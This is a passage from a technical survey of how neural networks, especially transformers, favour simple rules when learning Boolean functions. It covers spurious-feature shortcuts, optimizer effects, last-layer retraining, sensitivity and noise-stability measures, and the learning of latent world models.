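*How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024), by Abbe, Bengio and colleagues, generalizes the obstacle beyond parities. The globality degree of a task is the smallest number of input positions that together give usable information about the answer, when the learner also knows how often each symbol occurs in the input. It is high for a parity on half of the bits and for deciding whether a list of links forms one long cycle or several shorter ones. Experiments, and a proof under additional assumptions, indicate that Transformers cannot efficiently learn tasks with a high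 globality degree, a limit called the globality barrier.

Labeling the intermediate steps in the training data overcomes the barrier, as long as each step depends on only a few earlier values. Giving the model space for intermediate steps without labeling them is not enough. Some step-by-step formats still fail on inputs longer than those in training. The best results came from an "inductive" format, in which each step depends only on the question and the previous state. On some arithmetic tasks, this format worked on inputs up to six times as long as those in training.

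Easier examples can replace labeled steps. *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data* (2025) studies a task that chains k permutations. A statistical-query learner limited to polynomially many queries needs a number of examples exponential in k if it trains only on full-length chains. Gradient descent on a Transformer learns the task in polynomial time when the data also include shorter chains, either before the long ones or mixed in with them.

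Intermediate labels cannot make up for inputs missing from training. If bit 2 is always +1 during training, the label for the step x₁x₂ always equals x₁. A network can copy bit 1 at that step, carry out every later step correctly, and still give the wrong answer whenever bit 2 is −1.

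## When a simple spurious feature competes with the intended rule

Once some training examples contradict the shortcut and every string can occur, only the intended rule matches all the labels. Which rule the trained network follows then depends on how fast it learns each one, and on whether training ends before it has learned the intended rule.

In such data, the core feature defines the label, and the spurious feature is a different function that merely correlates with it. The minority group consists of the examples on which the spurious feature disagrees with the label, and q stands for its share of the training data. (Papers on the subject often write λ, which in some of them means this share and in others its opposite, 1 − q.)

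### A Boolean dataset with two features

Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, built a dataset of bit strings in which the core feature f_c and the spurious feature f_s are Boolean functions of separate sets of bits, and the remaining bits are irrelevant. The label y always equals f_c. With probability 1 − q, an example is a random string on which the two features agree, and with probability q, it is a random string on which they disagree. At q = ½, all strings are equally likely and the spurious feature carries no information about the label.

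If each feature is +1 on half of all strings, the correlation of any parity with the label is

E[y χ_S(x)] = f̂_c(S) + (1 − 2q) f̂_s(S).

For a learner that relies on these correlations, the label behaves like the core feature plus a scaled-down copy of the spurious one. Suppose the core feature is x₁x₂, the spurious feature is x₃ and q is 10%. Then the correlation with the label is 1 for x₁x₂, 0.8 for x₃ and 0 for every other parity. Unlike the small parities in a staircase, x₃ shares no bits with the larger term, so learning it does not help the network learn x₁x₂.

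The experiments used parities and thresholded staircases. A thresholded staircase outputs the sign of x₁ + x₁x₂ + … + x₁x₂⋯x_d. The d products in this sum behave like d independent random bits, so the function is a majority vote among them. For both kinds of function, d determines how hard the feature is to learn.

In most runs, Qiu and colleagues trained a two-layer network with 100 hidden units by stochastic gradient descent (SGD) on fresh strings. They used the logistic loss, which depends on the probability the network assigns to the correct label. They then measured the network's correlation with each feature on uniformly random strings, half of which belong to the minority group. On these strings, a faithful network has a core correlation of 1, and a network that uses only the shortcut has a core correlation of 0. They also measured a "decoded" correlation by keeping the hidden layer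 fixed, fitting a new last layer to predict one of the features on balanced data, and checking how well it predicted that feature. This shows what the hidden layer represents, even if the network's output doesn't use it.

### How the shortcut delays the core feature

When both features are parities, the spurious one has an advantage from the first step. As in the hidden-progress argument of Barak and colleagues, the initial gradients are Fourier coefficients of the majority function, and the spurious feature's gradient is multiplied by its correlation with the label, 1 − 2q. With 51 bits, a core parity of four bits gives each of its bits a gradient of about 0.0011. A spurious parity of two bits gives each of its bits 0.056 × 0.8 = 0.045 at q = 10%, about 40 times as much. The two gradients would be equal only at q = 49%, where the spurious feature predicts the label barely better than chance.

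The network therefore learns the spurious feature first, and this weakens the signal for the core feature. The best output that depends only on the spurious bits is

log((1 − q)/q) · f_s(x),

which corresponds to a probability of 1 − q that f_s is right. Under the logistic loss, each example contributes to the gradient in proportion to the probability that the network gives to the wrong label. That is q for a majority example and 1 − q for a minority example. The majority group's total contribution is then (1 − q) × q, and the minority group's is q × (1 − q). The two are equal, so the spurious feature gets no further push in either direction. The core feature still does, but the total is only 2q(1 − q), compared with ½ for a network that has learned nothing and faces no spurious correlation. Qiu and colleagues conclude that the gradient for the core feature shrinks by a factor of

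4q(1 − q).

The slowdown eases once the network has begun to learn the core feature and makes increasingly confident predictions from it. At that stage, the factor in the paper's formula approaches 2√(q(1 − q)), the square root of its initial value.

| Minority share q | Spurious output, log((1 − q)/q) | Core gradient early on | Core gradient late in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.41 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
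| 20% | 1.39 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| 10% | 2.20 | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| 1% | 4.60 | 0.040 | 0.20 |
| 0.1% | 6.91 | 0.004 | 0.063 |

(The last two columns are relative to training without a spurious correlation.)

In the measurements, too, training time hardly changed until the features agreed on about 80% of examples, then rose steeply. Qiu and colleagues suggest that this threshold might partly reflect the point where the spurious gradient overtakes the core gradient. For features of very different degree, that point is close to 50% agreement, so the later slowdown seems to explain the threshold better. Even at 99% agreement, the network eventually learned the core feature perfectly.

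Simpler spurious features caused longer delays, as the theory predicts, because the network learns them sooner and spends more of its training with the weakened gradient. But even a spurious feature nearly as complex as the core feature caused a delay.

The recovery at 99% agreement depended on unlimited fresh strings. When Qiu and colleagues trained on a fixed set of 20,000 strings with parities as features, many runs ended with a low core correlation, and the outcome varied greatly with the starting weights. If 1% of such a set is in the minority group, the group has only 200 strings, few enough for a network to memorize as exceptions.

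### Separate subnetworks and a shortcut that stays

The trained networks' hidden units fell into two groups. "Spurious" units put their large weights on the spurious bits early in training and kept them there. "Core" units, which had not taken part in that early growth, gradually built up weight on the core bits. This split appeared with parities of 4 and 10 bits and with staircases of degree 7 and 14, all at q = 10%. In a four-layer network, the core units of one layer took their input mainly from the core units of the layer below.

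Image classifiers showed a similar separation in their last layer. On Waterbirds, a dataset of land and water birds placed on land or water backgrounds, a refitted last layer relied on 135 units to predict the bird and 72 to predict the background. Only six units were in both sets.

Learning the core feature did not remove the spurious one. When the minority share q was 40%, the decoded spurious correlation fell as the network learned the core feature. At smaller shares, it stayed high throughout long training, even with weight decay.

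A simplified model explains the persistence. Suppose the network outputs γ_c f_c + γ_s f_s, where γ_c and γ_s are the strengths of its two parts. With φ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), its loss is

−(1 − q) log φ(γ_c + γ_s) − q log φ(γ_c − γ_s).

For γ_c = 0, the best γ_s is log((1 − q)/q), as before. As γ_c grows, the best γ_s falls toward half that value. At q = 10%, it falls from 2.2 toward 1.1. Qiu and colleagues write that it vanishes in the limit of infinite confidence. This contradicts their formula, but correcting it strengthens their conclusion that the shortcut remains. The network is right on every string once γ_c exceeds γ_s, so its answers can be faithful to the intended rule while part of its output still comes from bits that the rule never uses.

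These calculations begin after the network has learned the spurious feature, and they assume that the two subnetworks are already separate. Qiu and colleagues did not prove that training leads to this state.

### A proof that the shortcut can win

LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, analyzed training from the random starting weights onward for one small core feature. The input has d bits, the label is the XOR −x₁x₂, and the spurious feature is the single bit x₃. The network is an average of ReLU units,

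f(x) = average of a · [w · x]₊,

and SGD trains both a and w on the logistic loss, with a fresh batch at each step. Without a spurious correlation, earlier work by Glasgow had shown that such a network learns XOR from about d examples, up to logarithmic factors.

Training begins with a very short phase of sign alignment. While the network's outputs are near zero, each gradient step changes a unit's weight on x₃ by about η · a · (½ − q), where η is the learning rate. The direction of this change depends only on the sign of a, so a weight with the opposite sign shrinks to zero and then changes sign. This takes few steps because each weight starts out small compared with a. With d = 100, η = 0.05 and q = 10%, a typical weight needs about five.

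Once the signs match, the weight on x₃ grows exponentially, because it and a both grow faster as they get larger. The weights on x₁ and x₂ also grow geometrically in this phase but, as with any parity, a unit gets a signal for one of these bits only to the extent that it already has weight on the other. Their initial signal is therefore smaller than that for x₃ by a factor of about √d, and the spurious weight soon dominates every unit.

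The last phase takes most of the training time. In this phase, the spurious feature suppresses the signal for XOR for two reasons. First, the network now classifies majority examples with high confidence, so they contribute little to the gradient. Second, a ReLU unit can detect the product x₁x₂ only through strings on which x₁ and x₂ affect whether the unit is active. When the weight on x₃ is much larger than the others, x₃ alone nearly always determines whether the unit is active.

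The theorem covers networks with enough units, small starting weights, large batches and a small learning rate, and it requires that

q ≪ 1/log d,

meaning that the minority share must shrink faster than 1/log d as the number of bits grows. Training lasts about log(d)/η steps, roughly as long as the network would need to learn XOR without the spurious bit. With high probability, accuracy on the majority group then tends to 1 and accuracy on the minority group tends to 0. For large d, the network gives nearly every minority example the wrong answer, which is much worse than guessing.

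The condition on q comes from the last phase. There the weight on x₃ changes by about

η · w₃ · (1 − q − φ(γ))

per step, where γ is the typical size of the network's output. The growth would stop at γ = log((1 − q)/q), the same value that Qiu and colleagues derived for a network that uses only the spurious bits. In the proof, γ reaches about log log d by the end of training, where 1 − φ(γ) is about 1/log d. If q is much smaller than that, the spurious weight is still growing when training ends, and the suppression has only become stronger.

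### Correlation strength and training time

The theorem is compatible with the networks that learned the core feature at 99% agreement because the two results concern different conditions. In the experiments, q was fixed and training continued for as long as necessary, while in the theorem, q shrinks toward zero and training stops at a set time. The theorem does not rule out that the network learns XOR after that time.

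LaBonte and Muthukumar also studied the case where q stays fixed. The spurious weight then overshoots the value at which its growth should stop and starts to shrink, which weakens the suppression. In simulations with 100 bits and a large enough minority share, several units picked up the XOR signal around step 500. The network split into separate signal and spurious subnetworks, with more signal units at larger q, and it retained the spurious feature. These findings match those of the larger Boolean experiments, but for fixed q they rest on simulation because the proof fails in that case.

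For an idealized single unit, the paper calculates when the signal overtakes the shortcut. The signal grows at the rate

R = 2q(1 − q) log((1 − q)/q),

starting from the point where the spurious weight has settled. In the simulations, the signal weight started at around 0.001 and η was 0.05. With those values, the formula gives about 370 steps at q = 10%, 1,700 at 1% and 11,000 at 0.1%. A full network need not follow this schedule, but it shows how the same network can look like a permanent shortcut at one stopping time and a faithful solution at a later one.

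A high agreement rate in a dataset therefore doesn't by itself determine which rule the network will end up with. The outcome also depends on how long training lasts and how many distinct minority examples it includes. The recovery experiments used fresh data, which repeating a few minority examples many times does not provide.

### Adam and SGD

The results so far concern plain SGD, but most large models are trained with Adam or a similar optimizer. Adam divides each entry of the gradient by a running estimate of its size. A weight with a small but steady gradient therefore moves about as fast as one with a large gradient, which should reduce the advantage of the spurious feature.

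In *The Rich and the Simple*, Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested this on the Boolean dataset. The core feature was a thresholded staircase on 8 or 9 bits, the spurious feature was a single bit, and q was 10%. They trained small networks on 10,000 strings of 50 bits, chose the best learning rate for each optimizer, and compared the networks at similar training loss. The results are averages over five runs.

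| Core bits and starting weights | Test accuracy, SGD / Adam | Decoded core correlation, SGD / Adam | Decoded spurious correlation, SGD / Adam |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8, normal | 89.6% / 97.9% | 0.51 / 0.87 | 0.78 / 0.36 |
| 8, uniform | 95.6% / 97.3% | 0.75 / 0.84 | 0.54 / 0.42 |
| 9, uniform | 83.5% / 94.2% | 0.23 / 0.70 | 0.74 / 0.51 |

The test strings came from the same source as the training strings, so a network that only copied the spurious bit would score 90%. SGD did no better than that in two of the three settings. Adam did better in all three, though how much better depended heavily on the starting weights. In the first setting, it finished training with 99.2% accuracy and a decoded spurious correlation of 0.20. Networks trained with Adam also learned the spurious bit early but then largely lost it, so the persistence of the spurious bit that Qiu and colleagues observed on this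 dataset is partly due to SGD.

Adam's advantage over SGD helped accuracy less when the spurious correlation was very strong. Vasudeva and colleagues used images that paired a handwritten digit (spurious) with a car or truck (core), and measured accuracy on the group where each network did worst. When the digit and vehicle agreed in 95% of images, a standard image network reached 14% with Adam and 1% with SGD. At 99% agreement, both were close to zero. Refitting the last layer raised the 99% results to 71% for Adam and 60% for SGD, so the network trained with Adam had learned more about the core feature, but its original outputs did not reflect this.

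Their theory covers a different case, in which the inputs are clusters of points instead of bit strings and the network trains on unlimited data with a simplified loss. They prove that gradient descent learns a straight boundary between the classes, while Adam without momentum learns a bent one that is closer to optimal.

Treating features more equally can also do harm. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) examines Muon, a newer optimizer that makes the different directions of each weight update about equally large. The researchers added a spurious pixel to images of handwritten digits and trained models to recognize the digits. When the pixel was faint, SGD outperformed both Muon and Adam because it favors the dominant feature, which was then the digit. As the pixel became brighter, Muon overtook SGD. The better optimizer therefore depends on which feature is stronger, and someone unaware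 of the shortcut can't tell that in advance.

### Retraining the last layer

If the core and spurious features occupy separate units, it may be enough to change how much the output relies on each set of units. Last-layer retraining does this by keeping the earlier layers of a trained network and fitting a new last layer, ideally on data in which the minority and majority groups are the same size. Kirichenko and colleagues proposed this balanced version as Deep Feature Reweighting.

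On the Boolean data, Qiu and colleagues measured the average last-layer weight of each group of units.

| Last layer | Parity: core / spurious | Ratio | Staircase: core / spurious | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.53 / 0.97 | 1.6 | 1.38 / 0.77 | 1.8 |
| Retrained on the biased data | 0.57 / 0.16 | 3.6 | 0.17 / 0.08 | 2.1 |
| Retrained on balanced data | 0.57 / 0.01 | 57 | 0.17 / 0.01 | 17 |

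Balanced data nearly eliminated the spurious units' contribution. The simplified loss predicts this, because its best γ_s is zero at q = ½.

The improvement from biased data is harder to explain, because the best γ_s for a given γ_c stays the same if q does. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, investigated similar reports on two image datasets and two text datasets. They found that retraining did not improve on ordinary training when the new data had the same group balance as the old. Earlier methods that seemed to succeed without balanced data had usually balanced the groups indirectly. One of them gives more weight to examples the original network gets wrong, many of which belong to the minority group. Qiu and colleagues heavily penalized large last-layer weights and Hill and colleagues used no such penalty, so the penalty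 may explain the gain on the Boolean data.

Retraining the last layer can only use what the earlier layers represent. In the 9-bit staircase experiment, the network trained with SGD had a decoded core correlation of 0.23, so a refitted last layer was right on about 62% of balanced strings. In the setting of the XOR theorem, the signal weights barely grow during training, so the new layer has no signal subnetwork to use. Recent methods have the same limit. *Let Samples Sing in Chorus* (2026) finds and corrects biases without group labels while keeping the earlier layers fixed, and states that this works only if the core signal can still be recovered from them.

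### Methods that rely on early mistakes

Balancing the data requires knowing which examples belong to the minority group, but usually nobody has labeled them. Several methods try to infer the group from an early stage of training. Just Train Twice, the best known, trains a network briefly, then trains a second network with more weight on the examples the first got wrong. If the first network has learned only the shortcut, those examples are exactly the minority group.

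LaBonte and Muthukumar point out that that first stage has to last at least until the spurious feature dominates, since before then the network's mistakes are only weakly related to group membership. It must also end before the network has learned much of the core feature. Parities leave a long interval between these two points, because the network masters the small parity while its correlation with the large one is still zero. Qiu and colleagues confirmed that Just Train Twice and a similar method, SPARE, could identify the minority group during this interval.

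When both features are staircases, they begin with easy terms, so the network learns parts of each at the same time and there is no interval in which it has learned only the spurious one. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 examples are in the minority group, and an early network misclassifies 20% of the majority and 70% of the minority. Giving extra weight to the misclassified examples would then upweight 1,800 majority examples and 700 minority examples, so 72% of the extra weight would go to the wrong group.

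Qiu and colleagues tested four methods of this kind on two difficult datasets. One had staircases of degree 10 and 14 with 60,000 strings and q = 10%. The other paired pictures of cats and dogs (core) with pictures of trucks and cars (spurious), with q = 5%. The figures are core correlations.

| Training | Staircases | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.56 | 0.38 |
| Four methods based on an early network | −0.31 to 0.28 | −0.22 to 0.15 |
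| Ordinary, then last layer retrained on balanced data | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| Balanced data from the start | 0.76 | 0.70 |

All four methods did worse than no correction. They had previously succeeded mostly on benchmarks, such as colored digits, where the spurious feature was much simpler than the core feature.

Newer work still assumes that the spurious feature is stronger than the core feature, but states this more explicitly. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) uses a linear approximation to the network to prove that the spurious feature is learned faster early in training when it is frequent and stronger than the core feature. *Let Samples Speak* (2025) holds that a network becomes biased only when the spurious feature is stronger. The Boolean experiments suggest that this condition is too narrow, because a spurious feature almost as complex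 as the core feature still delayed learning of the core feature. On a limited dataset, such a delay can leave the network with a worse final rule.

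## Sensitivity, noisy inputs and the bias of transformers

Researchers who study transformers usually measure a function's simplicity by its sensitivity, the expected number of single-bit flips that change the output. Sensitivity and degree often give the same ordering of two functions, but they treat small amounts of high-degree weight differently. In a degree profile, even a small amount outweighs all the lower-degree weight, while sensitivity counts it only in proportion to its size.

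XOR with the pattern (−1, −1) withheld shows the difference. The interpolators x₀x₁ + c(1 − x₀)(1 − x₁) have a sensitivity of 2c² + 2(1 + c)². This is 2 for both the true rule (c = 0) and the min-degree interpolator (c = −1), and it reaches its minimum of 1 halfway between them, at c = −½. On the withheld pattern, the least sensitive interpolator outputs −1, which makes it exactly the OR function, while the min-degree interpolator outputs −3. Both outputs have the wrong sign, since the correct value is 1.

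Sensitivity is also easy to estimate. One can sample random strings, flip one random bit in each, and measure how often the network's answer changes. The fraction of flips that change the answer estimates sensitivity divided by n, which is about ½ for a random Boolean function.

### Transformers and LSTMs

In *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions*, Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2022) compared transformers with LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), a type of recurrent network. They first tested untrained networks on 20-bit strings. With weights drawn uniformly between −10 and 10, most transformers computed functions of very low sensitivity. LSTMs computed more sensitive functions, though still less sensitive than random functions. With the smaller initial weights used in practice, both had low sensitivity and the gap was narrower.

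They then trained both on 1,000 random 40-bit strings with random labels. Random labels follow no rule, so the sensitivity after fitting reflects the network's own tendencies. Sensitivity rose during training in both kinds of network, but the transformers ended with lower sensitivity.

Transformers did better on some actual rules and LSTMs on others. Transformers learned a parity of four bits out of 40, while LSTMs fitted the training strings perfectly but stayed near chance on new ones. LSTMs learned the parity of all 40 bits, which transformers failed to learn. Transformers also learned the four-bit parity when 5% to 20% of the training labels were wrong. Their training accuracy leveled off at the share of labels that were correct, so they had not memorized the wrong ones, although some began to after much longer training.

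Bhattamishra and colleagues do not think the low-sensitivity bias directly explains transformers' success on sparse parities. They also report two results that don't fit that explanation. On two datasets of movie reviews, transformers did not consistently become less sensitive than LSTMs, and on versions of the sparse tasks with variable-length strings, the two performed about equally well.

### Why sensitive functions are fragile

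Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, traced the bias to two parts of the architecture. An attention head averages over all n positions, so changing one bit typically moves the average by about 1/n. Layer normalization, which rescales each internal vector to a standard size, can make up for this. If the vector's entries are nearly equal, it divides by a very small standard deviation and magnifies tiny differences. A transformer that computes the parity of a long string needs either this magnification or large weights. Their first theorem states the trade-off:

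C · E[Blowup²] ≥ sensitivity/√(n log n) − H/n.

Blowup measures the total magnification across the layers, C grows with the size of the weights, and H is the number of attention heads. As strings get longer, the right side grows without limit for parity, whose sensitivity is n, but not for majority, whose sensitivity grows only like √n.

Dividing by a very small number also magnifies small changes to the weights. The second theorem shows that a tiny random change to the weights of a transformer with outputs of ±1 changes its output on long enough strings by a mean squared amount of at least about sensitivity/n. For parity, sensitivity/n is 1, the same error as always outputting 0. Weights that compute parity are therefore at a sharp minimum, a very narrow valley of the loss.

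The experiments agreed with this on strings of 4 to 30 bits. Sharpness rose steadily with length for parity, but was orders of magnitude lower and nearly flat for majority and for copying the first bit. When transformers learned the 25-bit parity, the loss fell to zero just as sharpness jumped. Writing out each running parity kept sharpness low even at lengths around 300, because each step then has a sensitivity of only 2.

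This explains why transformers avoid parities of very many bits, but not the min-degree bias on small rules. In a long string, XOR and OR of two bits both have a sensitivity of at most 2, so sensitivity/n is close to zero for both and the theorem doesn't predict a preference for either. The theorem also describes the shape of the loss, not the path training takes across it. To connect the two, Hahn and Rofin rely on gradient training's tendency to find flatter minima.

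### How much of parameter space computes a function

Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, replaced the average with the full distribution of sensitivity over strings. Their main theorem counts the strings with sensitivity zero, on which no single flip changes the answer. Take a transformer with L layers and internal vectors of D numbers, and draw its weights at random. With probability 1, for all sufficiently large n, it has at least

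n^((D − 1)/(2L) − 5)

such strings of length n. The proof shows that the weights for which layer normalization magnifies strongly on a given string fill only a tiny volume, and then combines this over strings and lengths.

A parity has no string of sensitivity zero, because flipping a relevant bit always changes the answer. The same is true of a single bit, which is a parity of size one. The weights that compute such a function at all lengths, with outputs a fixed distance from the decision threshold, therefore have zero volume. We could not have predicted this for the first bit from its average sensitivity, which is only 1. The theorem does not apply to majority, since nearly all its strings have sensitivity zero, and Kövér and colleagues conjecture that the weights that compute it have positive volume.

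A random Boolean function has on average one string of sensitivity zero, whatever the string length, and about 37% of random functions have none. The theorem therefore doesn't merely reflect how common insensitive functions are.

The paper calls functions without such strings "provably unlearnable", but its proof is about random weights, and extending it to trained networks is an inference. If training sampled at random from the weights that fit the data, it would almost never land in a region of zero volume. Gradient descent doesn't sample exactly this way, although the paper cites theory linking a solution's volume to how well networks generalize to it, and its trained transformers stayed biased toward low sensitivity.

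The theorem also applies only to long strings. A model with the dimensions of the language model LLaMA 7B (32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers) has an exponent of about 59. Below roughly 535 bits, n⁵⁹ exceeds the number of strings, so the guarantee can't apply at those lengths and may apply only at much greater ones. In the paper's experiments, trained transformers learned the first bit and majority at moderate lengths, but not parity.

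### Noise stability as a replacement

*Noise Stability of Transformer Models* (Haris, Zhang and Yoshida, 2026) proposes measuring a transformer's simplicity by noise stability, the correlation between its outputs on an input and on a noisy copy. One reason is that language models turn words into vectors of real numbers, for which flipping one bit has no natural counterpart. But noise can perturb every coordinate at once, and noise stability is still linked to a spectrum.

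Their other reason is that sensitivity gives loose bounds. Suppose a function's Fourier weights add up to 1. The weight at degree k or higher is then at most

- sensitivity/k, or
- (1 − Stab_ρ)/(1 − ρᵏ).

Suppose a function of 256 bits has 99% of its weight on the constant term and 1% on the parity of all the bits. Its sensitivity is 2.56, so the sensitivity bound allows up to 17% of the weight at degree 15 or higher. The noise-stability bound with ρ = 0.8 allows 1.04%, very close to the true 1%. The difference arises because the parity adds 256 times its weight to the sensitivity, while no term can reduce noise stability by more than its own weight. Neither bound is always better, since for a function equal to a single bit, the sensitivity bound is 6.7% and the noise-stability bound is 21%. On GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and Gemma, the noise-stability bounds were between two and almost ten times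 lower than the sensitivity bounds.

They also found that only five to ten tokens in a 256-token text had a large influence on a model's output. A standard theorem based on sensitivity gave an upper bound of 1,024, which is more tokens than the text contains. Noise stability does not explain this concentration either, because a majority vote among 256 bits is fairly stable under light noise but depends on all the bits equally.

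The paper turns the measure into a training penalty for giving different outputs on an input and its noisy copy. With this penalty, transformers learned addition modulo 113 in about 3,300 steps instead of 4,500, and learned sparse parities from partly wrong labels with a similar speed-up. The parity result is surprising because parities are the least stable functions of their size. In these tasks, no rule simpler than the intended one fitted the data. If the training data lacked an input pattern that distinguishes the intended rule from a simpler one, the same penalty would push the model toward the shortcut. For XOR trained without (−1, −1), the penalty is lower for OR, whose noise stability at ρ = 0.8 is 0.81, than for XOR, whose stability is 0.64.

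### When noise makes the simpler rule the better predictor

In the cases so far, the intended rule predicted the training labels at least as well as any other rule, but noise in the inputs can change that. *Trapped by Simplicity* (Peters, Deng and colleagues, 2026) studies data in which the label comes from the true string, but the learner receives a copy with each bit flipped with probability p. The goal is to learn the rule well enough to apply it to clean strings.

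Take the AND of three bits, written as 0 and 1, with a flip rate of 0.25. If the learner observes 111, the true string is 111 only if no bit flipped, which has a probability of 0.75³ = 0.42, so the label is more likely to be 0 than 1. A label of 1 is even less likely for every other observed string, so the best prediction is always 0.

| Rule | Accuracy on noisy strings | Accuracy on clean strings | Sensitivity |
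|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 85.5% | 100% | 0.75 |
| Always 0 | 87.5% | 87.5% | 0 |

Additional noisy data would only strengthen the evidence that "always 0" predicts better. AND is the best predictor only when (1 − p)³ exceeds ½, which requires a flip rate p below about 21%.

In general, the best predictor is the sign of what remains after the noise has multiplied each Fourier coefficient f̂(S) by (1 − 2p)^|S|, and it is usually simpler than the original. Peters and colleagues proved that for random functions of many bits, the average sensitivity of the best predictor is

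(n/π) · arccos(2p(1 − p)/(p² + (1 − p)²)).

On average, the sensitivity of the best predictor falls from 0.5n without noise to about 0.30n at a flip rate of 0.25, but at least one function has a best predictor that is more sensitive than the function itself.

Parities and the majority of an odd number of bits are exceptions, because each remains its own best predictor. A parity has only one Fourier term, so the noise shrinks it without changing its sign. For the majority of three bits, the noise produces ½ρ(x₁ + x₂ + x₃) − ½ρ³x₁x₂x₃, with ρ = 1 − 2p, which has the same sign as the majority on all eight strings.

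Transformers did well on these functions. Peters and colleagues trained 300 transformers and 300 LSTMs at every noise level to compute the majority of three or five bits in strings of 20 to 50 bits. Even at modest noise, the median transformer beat the best LSTM and came close to the best possible accuracy. On a parity of four bits out of 20, some transformers learned the rule from noisy strings, while LSTMs almost never did.

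They then tried 3,200 random functions, each depending on a few of ten input bits. Transformers generally failed to learn the true function unless it was close to the best predictor for noisy strings. This failure was not visible in the transformers' accuracy on held-out noisy strings, which was nearly as high as any rule could achieve. In the AND example, selecting the model with the best noisy validation score would even favor one that always outputs 0 over one that had learned AND.

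### The trap experiment

The failure on random functions doesn't by itself show a bias toward simplicity. When the simpler rule predicts the noisy data better, any learner that minimizes error should choose it. Peters and colleagues therefore searched for a function that is almost as accurate as its simpler alternative.

The chosen function outputs 1 when exactly three or four of its eight relevant bits are 1, and the flip rate is 0.2. From this, we can calculate that the best predictor for noisy strings outputs 1 when two, three or four of those bits are 1.

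| Rule | Accuracy on noisy strings | Accuracy on clean strings | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three or four 1s | 62.0% | 100% | 3.5 |
| Two, three or four 1s | 62.4% | 89.1% | 2.6 |

With the experiment's 20,000 validation strings, measured accuracy varies by about 0.3 points by chance, so noisy validation data can hardly distinguish the two rules. The transformers moved toward the simpler rule. The LSTMs also failed, but by memorizing their training strings.

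To test whether the preference for simplicity was responsible, the researchers added the term −λI to the transformers' loss, where I estimates the network's sensitivity. This penalizes low sensitivity. (The paper's abstract describes the penalty the other way round.) With λ near 1, the transformers learned the true function. Since only the preference had changed, this is good evidence that the bias determined whether they learned this function. The penalty is a weak remedy, because it worked only for a narrow range of λ, which someone without clean data would have no way to find. It also failed on a majority of four bits with a flip rate of 0.32, where the simpler rule predicts the noisy data much better.

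### MLPs and transformers on noisy parities

*Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) compares transformers with MLPs on parities that match the label only part of the time. Each parity depends on only half the bits in a block of d bits. The noise is in the labels, but for a parity, label noise is equivalent to flipping input bits. The label disagrees with the observed parity whenever an odd number of relevant bits flip, and whether this happens is independent of the observed string. With eight relevant bits and a flip rate of 5%, the label and the observed parity agree 72% of the time. The equivalence doesn't extend to functions such as AND, where wrong labels at a fixed rate below 50% leave the true rule as the best predictor.

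Transformers tolerated the noise better, while MLPs often memorized the wrong labels. MLPs did better on larger parities. With clean labels and 10,000 training steps, an MLP reliably learned blocks of up to 16 bits from 8,000 strings, and up to 22 bits from 80,000. The transformer also reached 16 bits with 8,000 strings, but did worse with more strings. The table gives its accuracy on blocks of 18 bits.

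| Training strings | Training / test accuracy, 10,000 steps | Training / test accuracy, steps in proportion to data |
|---|---|---|
| 2,400 | 99% / 54% | 82% / 49% |
| 8,000 | 89% / 76% | 87% / 71% |
| 24,000 | 59% / 55% | 79% / 61% |
| 80,000 | 51% / 50% | 100% / 100% |

The transformer memorized small sets of strings but could not fit large ones in a fixed number of steps, so the problem there was slow optimization. Longer training fixed this at 18 bits. At 22 bits, a transformer trained on 240,000 strings for ten times as many steps still fitted its training set less well than one trained on 24,000.

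Paren attributes the contrast to a stronger simplicity bias in transformers. The comparison can't isolate that cause, because the transformer had about 35 times as many parameters as the MLP, a different learning rate, and extra measures against overfitting.

One experiment trained these networks on data with shortcuts. Five small parities each matched the label 60% of the time, and a sixth, usually larger, always matched it. With 8,000 training strings, both architectures fitted about 99.9% of them, yet in most settings they failed to use the reliable parity once its block reached 10 bits. Fresh strings at every step helped the MLP, but the transformer often did worse with them. In Qiu and colleagues' experiments, a small MLP eventually learned the core feature from unlimited fresh data. A transformer with a limited number of steps may need some repeated data to learn it.

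## When a low-degree preference leads to the intended structure

In most of the cases so far, a preference for simple rules drew networks toward shortcuts, but it can favor the intended solution if a few hidden variables generate the data and many tasks depend on them. Zhang, Chen and Chen worked out conditions for this in *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* They call the hidden variables latent variables and an internal representation of them a world model.

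In this setting, a latent string z of d bits determines an observed string x of m bits, where m is at least d, and different latent strings produce different observed strings. The network receives only x as input. It has learned the world model if it computes the latent bits at an intermediate step, possibly with a simple change such as reordering.

### Flat and hierarchical solutions

Suppose there are three latent bits, and the observed bits are their running products:

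x₁ = z₁, x₂ = z₁z₂, x₃ = z₁z₂z₃.

The latent bits are then z₁ = x₁, z₂ = x₁x₂ and z₃ = x₂x₃. If the task is to output z₁z₃, a flat solution computes x₁x₂x₃ directly from the observed bits, while a hierarchical solution first recovers the three latent bits and then multiplies z₁ and z₃. Both give the same output on every string, so they differ only in structural faithfulness.

To compare them, Zhang and colleagues defined the realization degree, which adds up the degrees of all the functions in the chain. A function with several outputs counts once for each output. The flat solution has a realization degree of 3, while the hierarchical one has a realization degree of 7, with 1 + 2 + 2 = 5 from the latent bits and 2 from the final product.

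### From one task to many

For a single task, the best flat solution never has a higher total degree than a hierarchical one. The final step of a hierarchical solution is a sum of parities of latent bits, and each latent bit appears at most once in each parity. Substituting the formulas for the latent bits therefore gives a function of x whose degree is at most the sum of their degrees, which is the total degree of the representation without the final step. A companion article, *What is the "Correct" Definition of World Modeling?*, compares this to someone who only ever has to solve equations of the form x³ = a, and so would take cube roots and not bother with the general formula for cubic equations.

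With several tasks, the hierarchical solution pays for its representation only once. Call a task's saving the degree of its best flat solution minus the degree of its final step when the latent bits are available. Then

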